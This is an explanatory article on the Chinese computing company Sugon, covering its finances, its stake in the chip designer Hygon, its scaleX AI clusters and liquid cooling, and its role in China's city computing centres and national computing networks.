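# Sugon's AI Computing and Data-Centre Business

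## What is Sugon, and how does it make money from AI computing?

Sugon (中科曙光, formally Dawning Information Industry Co., Ltd.) is a Chinese maker of supercomputers, servers and data-centre equipment, based in Beijing. It grew out of the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body. Researchers there built the Dawning No. 1 supercomputer in 1993 under the 863 Program, a government scheme for high technology, and set up a company in 1996 to sell such machines. The Dawning 4000A in 2004 and the Dawning 5000A in 2008 reached the top ten of the TOP500, the international ranking of the fastest computers. Both used processors from the American company AMD.

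Sugon listed on the Shanghai Stock Exchange in November 2014, selling 75 million shares at 5.29 yuan each, according to 中科曙光's 2025 annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026). It had started in cloud computing in 2007 and set up cloud centres in a number of cities from 2009, and it later added servers and data centres for AI. The academy's institute controlled the company until 2026. In April of that year, Sugon announced in 中科曙光's *关于控股股东、实际控制人变化的提示性公告* (2026) that the institute's holding had fallen to 14.68% and that no shareholder controlled the company any longer. This change in legal status involved no transfer of shares. The institute is still by far the largest shareholder. Sugon's chairman, Li Jun, is the next largest, with 2.76% at the end of June, according to 中科曙光's half-year report (2026).

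### The terms of the trade

An accelerator card is a circuit board carrying a chip that does many calculations at once, such as a graphics processor (GPU). A server's ordinary processor runs the programs and passes the heavy arithmetic to the cards. Chinese announcements usually give an AI cluster's size in cards and its speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second (additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point). A PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOPS and an EFLOPS is 10^18.

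Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number. The FP64 format uses 64 bits, FP16 uses 16, and INT8, which holds only whole numbers, uses 8. With fewer bits, the same chip can perform far more operations per second, but the results are coarser. In its 2023 annual report, 中科曙光 (2024) says that advanced scientific research needs the highest precision, while the AI in driverless cars or traffic systems, which mainly handles speech, pictures and video, can work with 32 bits, 16 bits or even whole numbers.

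A computing speed therefore means little without its precision, which published totals often omit. The same report cites a government plan for national capacity of more than 300 EFLOPS by 2025, 35% of it for AI. In its report for 2025, Sugon cites a count by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, of 962 EFLOPS in June 2025, including 782 for AI. Neither total comes with a precision, so a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from new machines and how much from a different way of counting.

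Training creates an AI model. Computers process a large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output improves. Training a large model occupies many cards for weeks, and the cards must constantly exchange results. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests. A single server can often do this, so a data centre with slow links between its cards may be well suited to inference but poor at training.

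In China, a data centre built mainly for these two jobs is called an intelligent computing centre (智算中心). A traditional supercomputing centre runs simulations of weather, materials or oil fields, which generally need FP64. Operators of both kinds measure energy overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the site's total electricity use divided by what its computers use. A centre that draws 13 megawatts to run 10 megawatts of computers has a PUE of 1.3, and the other 3 megawatts go mostly to cooling. Sugon cites a government requirement that new large data centres have a PUE below 1.3 by the end of 2026, which helps explain why it sells cooling as well as computers.

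### What Sugon sells, and to whom

Sugon's core business is high-end computers, which range from ordinary servers to supercomputers and, since 2025, the scaleX family of tightly linked AI machines. It also sells storage systems, network-security and traffic-analysis equipment, cloud software, and whole data centres with liquid cooling from a subsidiary. Through a network of intelligent computing centres, Sugon rents out computing capacity, trains models for customers, and offers a platform for building AI applications.

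The accounts are much less detailed than the catalogue. 中科曙光's annual report divides its 2025 revenue of 14.96 billion yuan by product and by type of customer, as follows. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after subtracting the direct cost of what the company sold.

| 2025 | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change on 2024 | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| *By product* | | | |
| IT equipment | 12.50 | +6.8% | 27.3% |
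| Software, systems integration and technical services | 2.45 | +75.3% | 47.3% |
| *By customer* | | | |
| Public sector | 7.71 | +7.8% | 35.1% |
| Enterprises | 7.24 | +21.7% | 25.8% |

Sugon's accounts do not show how much it earns from AI computing, because neither product line covers AI alone. The equipment line combines AI servers with general servers, storage and other hardware. Sugon sold 238,959 complete machines in 2025, 10% fewer than the year before, but equipment revenue rose, so revenue per machine increased by roughly 19%. A shift towards more expensive AI servers could explain this, but so could higher component prices or a larger share of storage. The scaleX machines cannot have contributed much, because Sugon says in the same report, from April 2026, that they had not yet reached large-scale deployment in the market. A first big cluster had opened in Zhengzhou that February.

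Sugon doesn't report revenue from rented computing separately either. It most likely counts it under services, along with data-centre work, cloud contracts and custom development, the three activities it credits for the 75% jump. If so, renting brought in at most 16% of revenue in 2025, and probably a good deal less. The balance sheet also suggests that renting is a small business. The machinery Sugon leased out under operating leases had a book value of just 14 million yuan, though time on a shared cluster may be recorded as a service rather than a lease. On this evidence, Sugon makes its money mainly by selling hardware. Services have a higher margin and produced about a quarter of gross profit, more than their share of revenue.

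Five customers accounted for 82.6% of Sugon's sales in 2025. One of them, new to the top five that year, spent 2.9 billion yuan, or 19.4% of the total. Sugon identifies its customers by number rather than by name, and its board approved leaving customer and supplier names out of the 2026 half-year report, citing the sensitivity of the field. Sugon lists its markets as oil, power, weather forecasting, animation, government and industry clouds, and AI model developers. Nearly all sales are direct, and sales outside China came to only 3.2 million yuan.

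Sugon also receives state money outside its sales. At the end of 2025 it recorded 8.38 billion yuan, equal to a fifth of its total assets, as "special payables", an accounting item for funds received for a designated purpose, typically from government. Two projects, identified in the accounts only by number, made up 7.0 billion yuan of this. Sugon also booked 303 million yuan of "other income", largely government grants, down from 544 million in 2024.

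Sugon also plans to spend its new capital on products. In July 2026 it raised 8 billion yuan through convertible bonds, which holders can later exchange for shares. After costs, 3.5 billion is for an AI cluster system, 2.47 billion for all-in-one machines for both training and inference, and 2 billion for storage built on Chinese technology. The projects' target dates are July 2029 and July 2030, and by the end of July 2026 the company had spent less than 2% of the money.

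### Results in 2026

Sugon's revenue rose 38.75% from a year earlier to 12.238 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and its net profit rose 78.51% to 1.725 billion yuan, according to *中科曙光：前三季度归母净利润17.25亿元，同比增长78.51%*, a bulletin from the financial news service Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). Growth was faster in the third quarter, when revenue rose 60.7% and net profit more than tripled to 753 million yuan, than in the first half, when revenue rose 27.6% and net profit 33.3%. The summary of the half-year report does not split results by product, so these figures do not show whether equipment or services led the growth.

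Sugon attributed its profit growth to strong demand for computing in China. It said that it had sold more high-end computers and other equipment, that key customers had started using its core products, and that higher sales of high-margin software had lifted its overall gross margin, according to 每日经济新闻's report on the preliminary results, *中科曙光：2026年前三季度净利润同比增长78.48% 高端计算机等IT设备产品销量同比增加* (2026). This is consistent with the rise in net profit from about 11% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025 to about 14% a year later. *壹评级：中科曙光单季净利增逾两倍，产品结构优化驱动盈利跃升* (2026), an analysis by the financial broadcaster Yicai (第一财经), also attributes the gain to a richer mix of products, but says it remains to be seen whether the margin will last and how the timing of deliveries will affect cash.

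Sugon's growth rates also call for caution because its revenue and profit are spread unevenly across the year. In 2025 the fourth quarter brought 41% of annual revenue and 56% of annual profit, while the third quarter, the base for this year's tripling, earned just 237 million yuan. A few large deliveries falling in September instead of December could change the nine-month figures considerably, especially because five customers account for most of the sales.

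### Hygon: shareholding, supplier and failed merger

Part of Sugon's profit comes from its stake in Hygon (海光信息), a listed chip designer, rather than from its own sales. Sugon is Hygon's largest shareholder, with 27.96% at the end of 2023. In the bond prospectus printed in 中国证券报 (2026), the China Securities Journal, Sugon also describes Hygon as a supplier of both the ordinary processors and the accelerators (which Hygon calls DCUs) for its servers. The stake's book value was 7.03 billion yuan at the end of 2025.

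Sugon treats Hygon as an associate, a company it influences but does not control, so it adds its share of Hygon's profit to its own instead of consolidating Hygon's accounts. It does the same with its smaller associates. These shares totalled 684 million yuan in 2025, or 31% of Sugon's net profit of 2.176 billion. Hygon must account for nearly all of that, because 27.96% of its 2025 profit of 2.545 billion yuan would be about 710 million. That estimate is slightly above the total, possibly because the other associates lost money overall, Sugon's stake has shrunk since 2023, or accounting adjustments reduced its share. A fair working estimate is that Hygon contributes close to a third of Sugon's net profit.

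Income from associates also contributed to Sugon's profit growth. It rose by 123 million yuan in 2025, nearly half the increase in Sugon's net profit. Hygon has since grown faster, with revenue up 66.5% in the first half of 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China AI chip demand lifts Hygon revenue 67%, Sugon profit 34%*. Hygon therefore probably accounts for some of Sugon's profit increase this year, though Sugon mentions only its own products in its published explanation for the nine months.

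American export policy made Hygon more important to Sugon. In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put both companies on its Entity List, citing national security. Suppliers need a licence to sell American technology to a listed company, so Sugon could no longer count on getting the foreign chips its machines used. AMD, which had licensed a processor design to Hygon's joint ventures, could not license newer designs to them, but Hygon kept the design it had and developed it further. Sugon had already used Chinese processors in the Dawning 6000 of 2011, and after 2019 they became a safer supply than foreign ones. Sugon's annual report still lists reliance on advanced foreign components as a risk.

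In 2025 Sugon and Hygon tried to merge. Sugon suspended trading in its shares on 26 May, and on 6 June its board approved a plan for Hygon to absorb it. Hygon was to issue new shares to all of Sugon's shareholders in exchange for their Sugon shares, and to raise extra capital at the same time. Although Sugon was Hygon's largest shareholder, the two companies were close in size. In 2025 Hygon had revenue of 14.38 billion yuan against Sugon's 14.96 billion, and made a larger profit. Sugon's board called the deal off on 9 December. It gave general reasons: the deal was large, involved many parties and had taken a long time to work out, and the market had changed considerably since planning began.

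Sugon and Hygon remain separate listed companies with a shared director, Li Jun. How much they trade with each other is hard to establish. Sugon reported 373 million yuan of purchases from its associates in 2025, under 4% of its procurement, but gave no separate figure for Hygon. Server makers can also get chips through intermediaries. In August 2026 Sugon's board proposed a higher limit for that year's dealings with a related company, whose name it withheld. Li abstained from the vote, but he also chairs another Sugon affiliate, so his abstention does not establish whether the company was Hygon.

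## How do Sugon's AI clusters and liquid cooling work?

A large AI model does not fit on one accelerator card. During training, the computer must hold the model's parameters and several working values for each, which takes about 16 bytes per parameter in a common method. A model with a trillion parameters therefore needs some 16 terabytes (TB) of memory, as much as 160 cards with 100 gigabytes (GB) each. Engineers split the model across cards and run copies of it on different parts of the training data to finish sooner. The cards need each other's results and do no useful work while waiting for them.

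Communication takes up 30% to 50% of the time in large training runs, according to unnamed research cited by 马俊 of the Global Times. If communication takes 40 hours of a 100-hour run and the cards cannot calculate during that time, cards that are twice as fast would cut the run to 70 hours rather than 50, because the 40 hours of communication remain.

### Links inside a supernode

A typical AI server holds eight cards. Direct links join those eight, but data for another server has to pass through processors and a network, which adds delay, as Zhou Tao of the computer maker Lenovo explained in China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026). A supernode extends the direct links to dozens or hundreds of cards.

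The direct links also let a card in Sugon's smaller supernode, the scaleX40, reach another card's memory by its address, according to 李 (2026), in *环球产业对话之863计划*. On an ordinary network, software has to pack the data into a message and send it. Direct access suits the frequent exchanges between cards when engineers split one layer of a model across several of them. It also suits mixture-of-experts models, which route each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the model, often on different cards.

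Sugon launched the larger scaleX640 in November 2025. The company says the system fits 640 cards in a single cabinet, and claims a 30% to 40% gain over conventional designs on trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts models (李, 2025, *2025世界互联网大会:中科曙光发布全球首款单机柜640卡超节点scaleX640*). The boards that carry cards plug in at right angles to the boards that carry switches, which keeps the connections short.

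The single cabinet apparently holds the computers but not all of their cooling equipment. Sugon calls the layout "one drives two" (一拖二). Soochow Securities, a broker that recommends Sugon's shares and relies largely on the company's publicity, says one condensing unit serves two computing cabinets, which hold 1,280 cards in total. BestHub's *Inside scaleX640*, on a website for developers, puts the unit's cooling capacity at 1.72 megawatts (MW), or 860 kilowatts (kW) per cabinet. That matches the figure of "more than 860 kW" in the 2025 annual report of 曙光数创, Sugon's cooling subsidiary. If every two cabinets share one cooling unit, a cluster of 16 supernodes has 16 computing cabinets and eight cooling units, so a fair comparison of floor space would count all 24.

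Zhang Peng, a senior vice-president of the group company 曙光数创, told China Electronics News in July 2026 that a recent project had 800 servers, with 64 chips in each cabinet. That doesn't match the advertised 640 cards per cabinet. Zhang may have meant 64 chips per server, in which case ten servers would make up a 640-card cabinet and the project would have 51,200 cards. The figure could also be a slip or a misprint.

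A scaleX640 needs a purpose-built room. Zhang says a server cabinet usually drew a few dozen kilowatts until 2024, and Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, describes cabinet-sized supernodes as custom systems that need a lot from a building's power supply. In March 2026 Sugon launched the scaleX40, a 40-card box that fits a standard cabinet, for customers without such a room. Its stated speed is 28 PFLOPS at FP8, an 8-bit format. Its boards also plug directly into one another, without cables.

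Sugon says a scaleX40 costs about as much as five eight-card servers, trains models 2.2 times as fast and runs inference up to 3.3 times as fast. Li Bin also told 李 that customers get four to five times the benefit for the same money, which is more than either speedup supports.

### The network between supernodes

On 18 December 2025, at a conference in Kunshan, Sugon showed a cluster of 16 scaleX640 supernodes with 10,240 cards in total. 李 (2025), in *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*, gives its total speed as more than 5 EFLOPS but does not state the numerical precision. The supernodes are connected by scaleFabric, a network Sugon developed itself.

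ScaleFabric uses remote direct memory access (RDMA). On an ordinary network, each machine's operating system handles incoming data and copies it from one area of memory to another. With RDMA, the network card writes straight into the other machine's memory, and the processors do little beyond setting up the transfer. The network is also "lossless", meaning a sender holds data back until the next switch has room for it, so switches do not drop data when traffic is heavy.

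Each network port has a stated speed of 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB per second, so sending 100 GB through one port takes two seconds. Soochow Securities puts the total speed of the links inside a scaleX640 supernode at more than 570 TB per second, or about 900 GB per second for each card, roughly 18 times the speed of one network port. The two figures may count traffic differently, but the gap is wide enough that engineers dividing up a model keep the heaviest exchanges inside a supernode and use the network for less frequent ones, such as combining the corrections from different copies of the model.

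In *ScaleFabric*, Lockwood (2026) classifies Sugon's network as an implementation of InfiniBand, an established standard for supercomputer networks, and lists a network card and two switches with 80 ports each. NVIDIA, the main supplier of InfiniBand equipment, already sells an 800-gigabit-per-second version.

Sugon states a latency (delay) of less than one microsecond, and 杨洁 of the China Securities Journal gives 0.9 microseconds end to end. These figures probably describe a short path. In a standard tree layout, two layers of 80-port switches can connect 3,200 ports and three layers can connect 128,000, so a network for 100,000 cards with one port each needs three layers. Its longest routes cross five switches. Soochow Securities puts the delay at about 0.26 microseconds per switch, so the switches would add about 1.3 microseconds on those routes.

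Sugon also says that one subnet, the part of a network under a single manager, can hold more than 110,000 cards. Standard InfiniBand identifies ports by 16-bit addresses, which allow about 49,000 ports per subnet. In the report of the December launch, 李 says that scaleFabric improves on traditional InfiniBand by a factor of 2.33, and 2.33 times 49,000 is about 114,000. Sugon has apparently enlarged the range of addresses, so operators don't have to divide a very large cluster into several subnets with routers between them. However, the figure is a limit on size and gives little indication of how efficiently one job would run across so many cards. Li Bin told 杨洁 that going from 10,000 cards to 100,000 takes more than multiplying by ten, because a weakness in any one part can drag down the whole system.

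### Storage and breakdowns

The cluster reads its training data from ParaStor, Sugon's distributed storage system, which spreads files over many servers so that thousands of cards can read and write at once. The cluster also uses storage to recover from failures. If each card fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,240 cards has five or six failures a day. Operators therefore save the state of a training run at intervals and restart from the last copy after a failure. Each save is about 16 TB for the trillion-parameter model described above, and it interrupts training if storage is slow.

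ParaStor came first in two 2026 lists of the IO500, a ranking of storage systems, according to *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (陈, 2026). One list covers production systems of any size and the other covers tests with ten client machines. The IO500 tests how fast a system reads, writes and finds files, so the result supports Sugon's claims about storage but not about training. Sugon also says that its storage design raises card utilisation by 55%. This is hard to interpret without a starting level, because a 55% increase would take a poorly run cluster from 40% to 62%, or a well-run one from 60% to 93%.

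Sugon claims availability of up to 99.99%, which allows 53 minutes of downtime a year. When it launched the scaleX640, it reported a stability test of just over 30 days, which is too short to establish that figure.

### Different cards and CUDA

Sugon says the cluster accepts accelerator cards from several makers. Its largest installation is the Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, which the company says has 100,000 Chinese-made cards. According to 陈, the installation uses chips from Hygon, among others.

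Most AI software was written for Nvidia's cards and relies on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, either directly or through a framework such as PyTorch. Soochow Securities describes Hygon's software as a "CUDA-like" environment. This kind of compatibility generally means that programmers can recompile existing source code with Hygon's tools after fairly few changes. Programs already compiled for Nvidia's chips will not run, and code tuned by hand for those chips may run slowly or need rewriting. Sugon advertises that it has adapted more than 400 large models to the cluster, which suggests that not every model runs unchanged.

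A buyer can choose among several brands of card at the start, but switching later or running one training job on a mixture of cards is harder because each maker has its own software tools. Gao Linli of the chip designer Moore Threads told China Daily that adapting to all of these tools costs developers too much.

### Supercomputing and AI in one machine

The Sugon 8000 runs scientific simulations and AI on a shared pool of cards. Computing centres that serve both scientists and AI developers often have separate sections, one with chips for FP64 simulations and another with chips for low-precision AI. Sugon says its system handles every precision from FP64 to INT8, so the operator can assign free cards to either kind of work. It calls this "native fusion of supercomputing and intelligent computing" (原生超智融合). Sugon's chairman, Li Jun, argued in a speech covered by 环球网's *中科曙光scaleX万卡超集群智博会首秀*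 (2026) that science will increasingly combine the two. For example, a laboratory might simulate some molecules at high precision, train a model on the results, and use the model to pick the next molecules to simulate.

This flexibility takes up space on the chip. The area of a multiplier circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of significant bits it handles. An FP64 number has 53 of these bits and an FP16 number has 11, so an FP64 multiplier needs about 23 times the area of an FP16 one. Designers offset part of this by making one large multiplier perform several small multiplications at once. Even so, a chip with strong FP64 performance generally has less room for the low-precision units that AI uses. A customer who only trains language models pays for FP64 circuits that stay idle, while a national centre with many scientific users has more reason to buy them. Separate FP64 and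 FP16 speeds for each card would show the size of this trade-off.

### Two ways of cooling with liquid

Short links require cards to sit close together, which concentrates their heat. 曙光数创's annual report puts the limit of air cooling at about 800 watts per chip, while Nvidia's B200 can draw 1,000. Zhang Peng says good cooling can also make up some of the performance gap that arises because China's domestic chips are made with less advanced processes. He told China Electronics News that, by the company's own calculations, better cooling technology and materials can improve a chip's performance by more than 15%.

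In cold-plate cooling, a hollow copper or aluminium plate sits on each of the hottest chips. Pumps push a coolant through the plate, where it absorbs heat without touching the electronics. The warm coolant flows to a heat exchanger and passes its heat to a separate water loop, which usually releases it outdoors through a cooling tower. Fans still cool the other parts of the server.

In immersion phase-change cooling, the circuit boards sit in a non-conducting fluid with a low boiling point, without cooling plates. The fluid boils on the hot chips, absorbing a lot of heat while its temperature barely rises. The vapour condenses in a heat exchanger and the liquid flows back to the boards, while cooling water carries the heat outside. At the Zhengzhou site, 杨洁 saw bubbles rising from chips in the clear fluid. ServeTheHome's *Sugon Nebula Phase Change Immersion Cooling a Unique Platform* reported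 that Sugon had shown an earlier machine of this kind at an American conference in 2018.

Zhang expects both methods to grow. Operators can add cold plates to an existing data centre, and these provide enough cooling for most inference. Immersion needs special tanks, so it suits new buildings with very dense cabinets, mainly for training. The company's newest immersion cabinet handles 900 kW.

Liquid that enters the system warmer can shed its heat to the outside air without refrigeration, but it cools the chips less well. Chips usually have to stay below about 90 °C. 曙光数创 designs for incoming liquid at 40 °C, which leaves a difference of about 50 degrees to drive heat from the chips into the liquid.

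### What a PUE of 1.04 means

Sugon states a PUE of 1.04 for its immersion systems. At that level, a site with 10 MW of computers draws 10.4 MW in total, 2.6 MW less than it would at a PUE of 1.3. Over a year of continuous operation, that saves nearly 23 million kilowatt-hours.

PUE measures only the building's overhead. Two sites can have the same PUE even if one has less efficient chips and uses twice as much energy to train the same model. This matters for Sugon because its Chinese chips are made with less advanced manufacturing processes.

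PUE does not count water use either. Zhang estimates that Chinese data centres use 1.5 to 2 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of heat, though new sites aim for much less. At that rate, 10 MW of computers would use 130 to 175 million litres a year. PUE also excludes the production, leakage and disposal of the coolant. Immersion fluids are often fluorinated compounds, some of which persist in the environment. 陈 says only that the Sugon 8000 uses a Chinese-made fluid.

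A PUE of 1.04 is very unlikely to be a yearly average for these clusters. 李 reported a PUE "as low as" 1.04 for the scaleX640 in December 2025, before the first clusters in Zhengzhou started trial operation. 杨洁 gave the same number for the Sugon 8000 in the week Sugon announced its completion. Sugon may have taken the figure from a design calculation, a short test or an older site. It would also be hard to achieve across a whole building, because pumps, lighting, power-conversion losses and cooling for other equipment would all have to fit within the extra 0.4 MW.

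### The cooling subsidiary

曙光数创 (Sugon Data Energy) began work on liquid cooling in 2011 because Sugon's densely packed supercomputers were overheating. It released its first cold-plate product in 2015 and first installed immersion phase-change cooling for a customer in 2019. Its shares have traded on the Beijing Stock Exchange since 2022. Demand came much later than the company had expected, and Zhang dates the surge to 2025.

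The surge has raised sales but not profits. The figures below come from the company's annual report and, for 2026, from Yicai.

| Million yuan | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Sept 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 650 | 506 | 882 | 326 |
| Net profit | 104 | 61 | 37 | −119 |
| Cash flow from operations | 62 | −105 | −438 | −471 |

Lower government grants explain much of the fall in profit in 2025. Excluding grants and other one-off items, profit rose from 22 million yuan to 33 million yuan. Immersion products brought in 458 million yuan, nearly five times as much as in 2024, at a gross margin of 36%. Cold-plate products brought in 299 million yuan at a gross margin of only 10%, which the company blames on fierce competition.

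The immersion business seems to depend heavily on Sugon. 曙光数创's largest customer in 2025, which it does not name, was a related party that accounted for 43% of sales. 曙光数创 credits its growth partly to "large-scale deployment" of the scaleX640, but Sugon wrote in the same month that its scaleX machines had not yet reached large-scale deployment. Both statements can be true if most of the early cabinets went to a few projects in which Sugon was closely involved, such as Zhengzhou.

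In 2026, sales shifted toward cold plates, the less profitable product. Cold-plate sales reached 209 million yuan in the first half, about 85% of revenue, according to 中财网's *曙光数创金刚石铜散热突破热墙 AI液冷订单海内外放量* (2026). In a later bulletin, 中财网 gives a gross margin of 8.4% for these products and names them as the main cause of the loss.

The nine-month loss of 119 million yuan was 71% larger than a year earlier, but the company usually loses money until the fourth quarter, when it earned 68% of its 2025 revenue. At the end of September 2026 it held 1.3 billion yuan of inventory, four times its sales for the year to date. The company says it bought or built this stock for existing orders, and that some of it is in projects customers have not yet accepted.

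## What has Sugon built for Chinese cities and the national computing networks?

### City and regional centres

Sugon's work for cities began with cloud computing for government offices. Sugon paid for, built and ran a cloud centre in Chengdu, which opened in 2009, and the city government bought a set amount of service at regular intervals. This arrangement became known as the "Chengdu model", according to 中国电子报 (2018), the China Electronics News. By April 2018 the centre hosted more than 250 applications for over 80 city departments, and Sugon had centres in more than 40 cities. The model spares a city the upfront cost, but the company bears the risk that the government buys less than expected.

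Elsewhere Sugon works with local partners. In Xinjiang, a Sugon cloud company and a local firm, Xinjiang Northwest Star, took charge of running a cloud centre that the regional government gave official status in January 2014, according to XJIPC, a Chinese Academy of Sciences research institute in the region. In Hubei, Sugon has a stake in a company set up for a regional intelligent computing centre, with a book value of 5.7 million yuan at the end of 2025, according to Sugon's bond prospectus. Unless losses have reduced its value, a stake that small could not pay for a large AI cluster, so most of the money would have to come from other shareholders, lenders or government.

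Sugon told the Shanghai Stock Exchange in May 2026, in a reply to questions about its bond issue, that it intends to sell its newest AI clusters to large internet companies and to the builders and operators of computing centres. It supplies the servers, network, storage, cooling and management software. After a sale, the centre's owner bears the risk that the machines stand idle.

Local governments have several reasons to take that risk. A 2020 planning guide by the State Information Center, a government research body, lists the growth of the AI industry, the use of AI in other industries and better public administration. A city can also use a centre to attract companies. Jiujiang, in Jiangxi province, subsidises computing and electricity and has set up a 2-billion-yuan industry fund that gives priority to power and computing infrastructure, according to 张 and 徐 (2026). Hefei planned its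 advanced computing centre, with 120 cabinets and more than 1,500 servers, partly for research in quantum communications, robotics and new-energy vehicles, according to China Daily's *Hefei Advanced Computing Center gears up to start operations* (2022), which does not name the supplier.

One of the better-documented Sugon centres is in Bishan, a district of Chongqing. It had a capacity of 50 PFLOPS at the end of 2023, according to *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告* (2024), a study of data-centre districts by Tsinghua University's Institute for Global Industry and a research centre in Inner Mongolia. The study doesn't state the precision for that figure. It gives an efficiency of 106 PFLOPS per megawatt, which implies a power draw of about half a megawatt. The centre uses immersion cooling and has 42 petabytes of storage.

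The Bishan centre's operator is less certain. Alongside its account of the district, the study describes a 40-cabinet, 50-PFLOPS centre in Chongqing belonging to Terminus (特斯联), a smart-city company. Bishan had only one working data centre, so the two descriptions probably refer to the same site, with Terminus as Sugon's customer or partner. The 200 "standard racks" the study counts in Bishan could easily be 40 dense cabinets, because a standard rack is a unit of power, usually 2.5 kilowatts. The study gives no construction cost.

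Sugon's own totals are much larger. In 2022 the company advertised a computing service with more than 200,000 accelerator cards in over ten data centres, some its own and some its partners'. In the May 2026 filing it claims to have deployed more than 500,000 cards in over 20 large clusters during the past decade. It also says it has helped build or run centres in more than 30 cities, with over 30 EFLOPS of AI capacity.

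The 30 EFLOPS figure is a poor guide to the cities' computing capacity because the filing doesn't state the precision or break the total down by city. At the speed Sugon states for its 10,240-card cluster, the 60,000 cards it had installed in Zhengzhou by then would alone provide about 29 EFLOPS. Sugon may have left Zhengzhou out of the total, or counted older centres at a higher precision.

### East Data, West Computing

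The Chinese government launched East Data, West Computing (东数西算) in 2022 to move data processing from the crowded east to places with cheaper power and land. Four of the programme's eight hubs serve the big population centres: the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region in the north, Chengdu-Chongqing in the south-west, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, and the Greater Bay Area, which covers Hong Kong, Macao and nearby cities in Guangdong. The other four are in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Within the hubs, the government has designated ten clusters where data centres should concentrate.

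Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is attractive for data centres because electricity cost them 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour in 2023 and the average temperature of about 5 °C makes cooling cheap. Data takes around 10 milliseconds to travel to Beijing and back. This delay hardly matters for backups, or for training a model, where the cards exchange their results inside the building. It matters more for financial trading or factory control, which need computers nearby.

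The Tsinghua study gives figures for data-centre districts in the hubs at the end of 2023. The table shows the five districts that scored highest for "green computing", along with Bishan. Horinger came first, but the study's co-publisher is based there.

| District | Hub | Standard racks | Racks in use | Capacity (PFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | Inner Mongolia | 177,000 | 60.9% | 2,553 |
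| Gui'an | Guizhou | 153,000 | 58% | 1,005 |
| Zhongwei | Ningxia | 87,000 | 89.6% | 1,620 |
| Zhangbei | Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | 79,000 | 85% | 1,360 |
| Jining | Inner Mongolia | 38,000 | 67.5% | 607 |
| Bishan | Chengdu-Chongqing | 200 | not given | 50 |

Bishan is the clearest case of a Sugon installation in a hub, though it is far smaller than the others. Sugon also worked on a supercomputing centre in Gui'an with Huaxintong, a Guizhou chip company. A Xinhua report, reposted by the trade site Laoyaoba, described their plan to finish a first phase of about 1 PFLOPS in 2017, five years before Guizhou became a hub under the programme.

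Sugon makes a much broader claim in its May 2026 filing, where it says it is deeply involved in East Data, West Computing and is one of the main builders of national supercomputing centres and computing hubs. It names no contract under the programme to support this, and the installation it cites immediately afterwards is the one in Zhengzhou, in Henan province, outside all eight hubs. Sugon may well have sold servers to many data centres in the hubs, but the documented projects are too few and too small to establish a leading role.

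### How fully are the centres used?

China usually measures data-centre use by the share of racks that hold working equipment. The government aimed for a national average of 55% by the end of 2021 and 60% by the end of 2023. The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by the industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies, calls for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where the share is below 50%.

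Rack use is a poor measure of how busy AI centres are, because a rack of idle cards still counts as occupied. A better measure would be the share of available card-hours (one card working for one hour) that customers use. None of the figures above measures this.

杨雪 of Science and Technology Daily wrote in *国产算力，撑起AI产业脊梁* (2026), without giving figures, that many supercomputing and AI centres had unused capacity even though a shortage of computing was holding back industry. 杨雪 blames poor matching of supply and demand, and incompatible hardware and software. For example, an AI company whose code was written for Nvidia's cards may wait for those cards while a centre with a different brand has unused capacity.

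Sugon senior vice-president Li Bin dismissed fears of a bubble in a July 2026 interview with 杨洁. Li said that demand had persisted and that AI agents, which call a model many times to carry out long tasks, had greatly increased it that year, though some people might be exaggerating. Li also said that a 100,000-card cluster does not suit every use and that no large model could yet make good use of so many cards. A cluster of that size therefore needs many customers at once.

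Official figures support what Li said about demand. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, said that China's daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, rose from 100 billion at the start of 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026. A local official in the western city of Hami said that companies had been visiting almost every day since March to ask about computing, according to China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026).

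However, growing demand does not necessarily fill a city's older centre. Large internet companies handle many of these requests in their own data centres, and a cluster with slow links or unfamiliar chips may still attract few customers. The risk of oversupply is therefore probably greatest in small and older centres. If their owners cannot fill them, Sugon could later receive fewer repeat orders.

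### The National Supercomputing Internet

The National Supercomputing Internet (国家超算互联网) connects existing data centres and sells access to them through a single website, to put idle capacity to use. East Data, West Computing, by contrast, is mainly about where to build data centres. The supercomputing platform opened in April 2024 under the guidance of the Ministry of Science and Technology. Cao Zhennan, a Sugon vice-president, compares it to the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao.

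Users register on the SCNet website and choose AI computing, supercomputing, storage or a server. The platform also has an app store with ready-made software, and developers can send requests to hosted AI models without renting cards. In July 2026 it began giving each new user 200 card-hours, 10 million tokens and 500 gigabytes of storage, as 赵广立 of China Science Daily reported in *国家超算互联网核心节点正式上线！* (2026). The card-hours would run 10,000 cards for 72 seconds or an eight-card server for 25 hours, which is enough to test a program or adjust a small model.

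By August 2026 the National Supercomputing Internet had more than 3.5 million processor cores and 250,000 GPU cards, according to 赵广立's report *国家发改委“点名”郑州超算互联网核心节点* (2026). In September it had over 1.7 million registered users and ran an average of more than 300,000 jobs a day, according to *国家スパコンインターネット、1日平均ジョブ数が30万件突破* (2026), from the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online (人民網). More than 880 sellers had taken about 240,000 orders in its application market.

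The number of registered users overstates the number of paying customers. Even if every order in the application market came from a different person, about six in seven users had ordered nothing there. User numbers rose from 1.4 million in July to 1.7 million in September, just after the free offer began. The number of jobs is better evidence of use, although a job can range from a short test to a run on thousands of cards.

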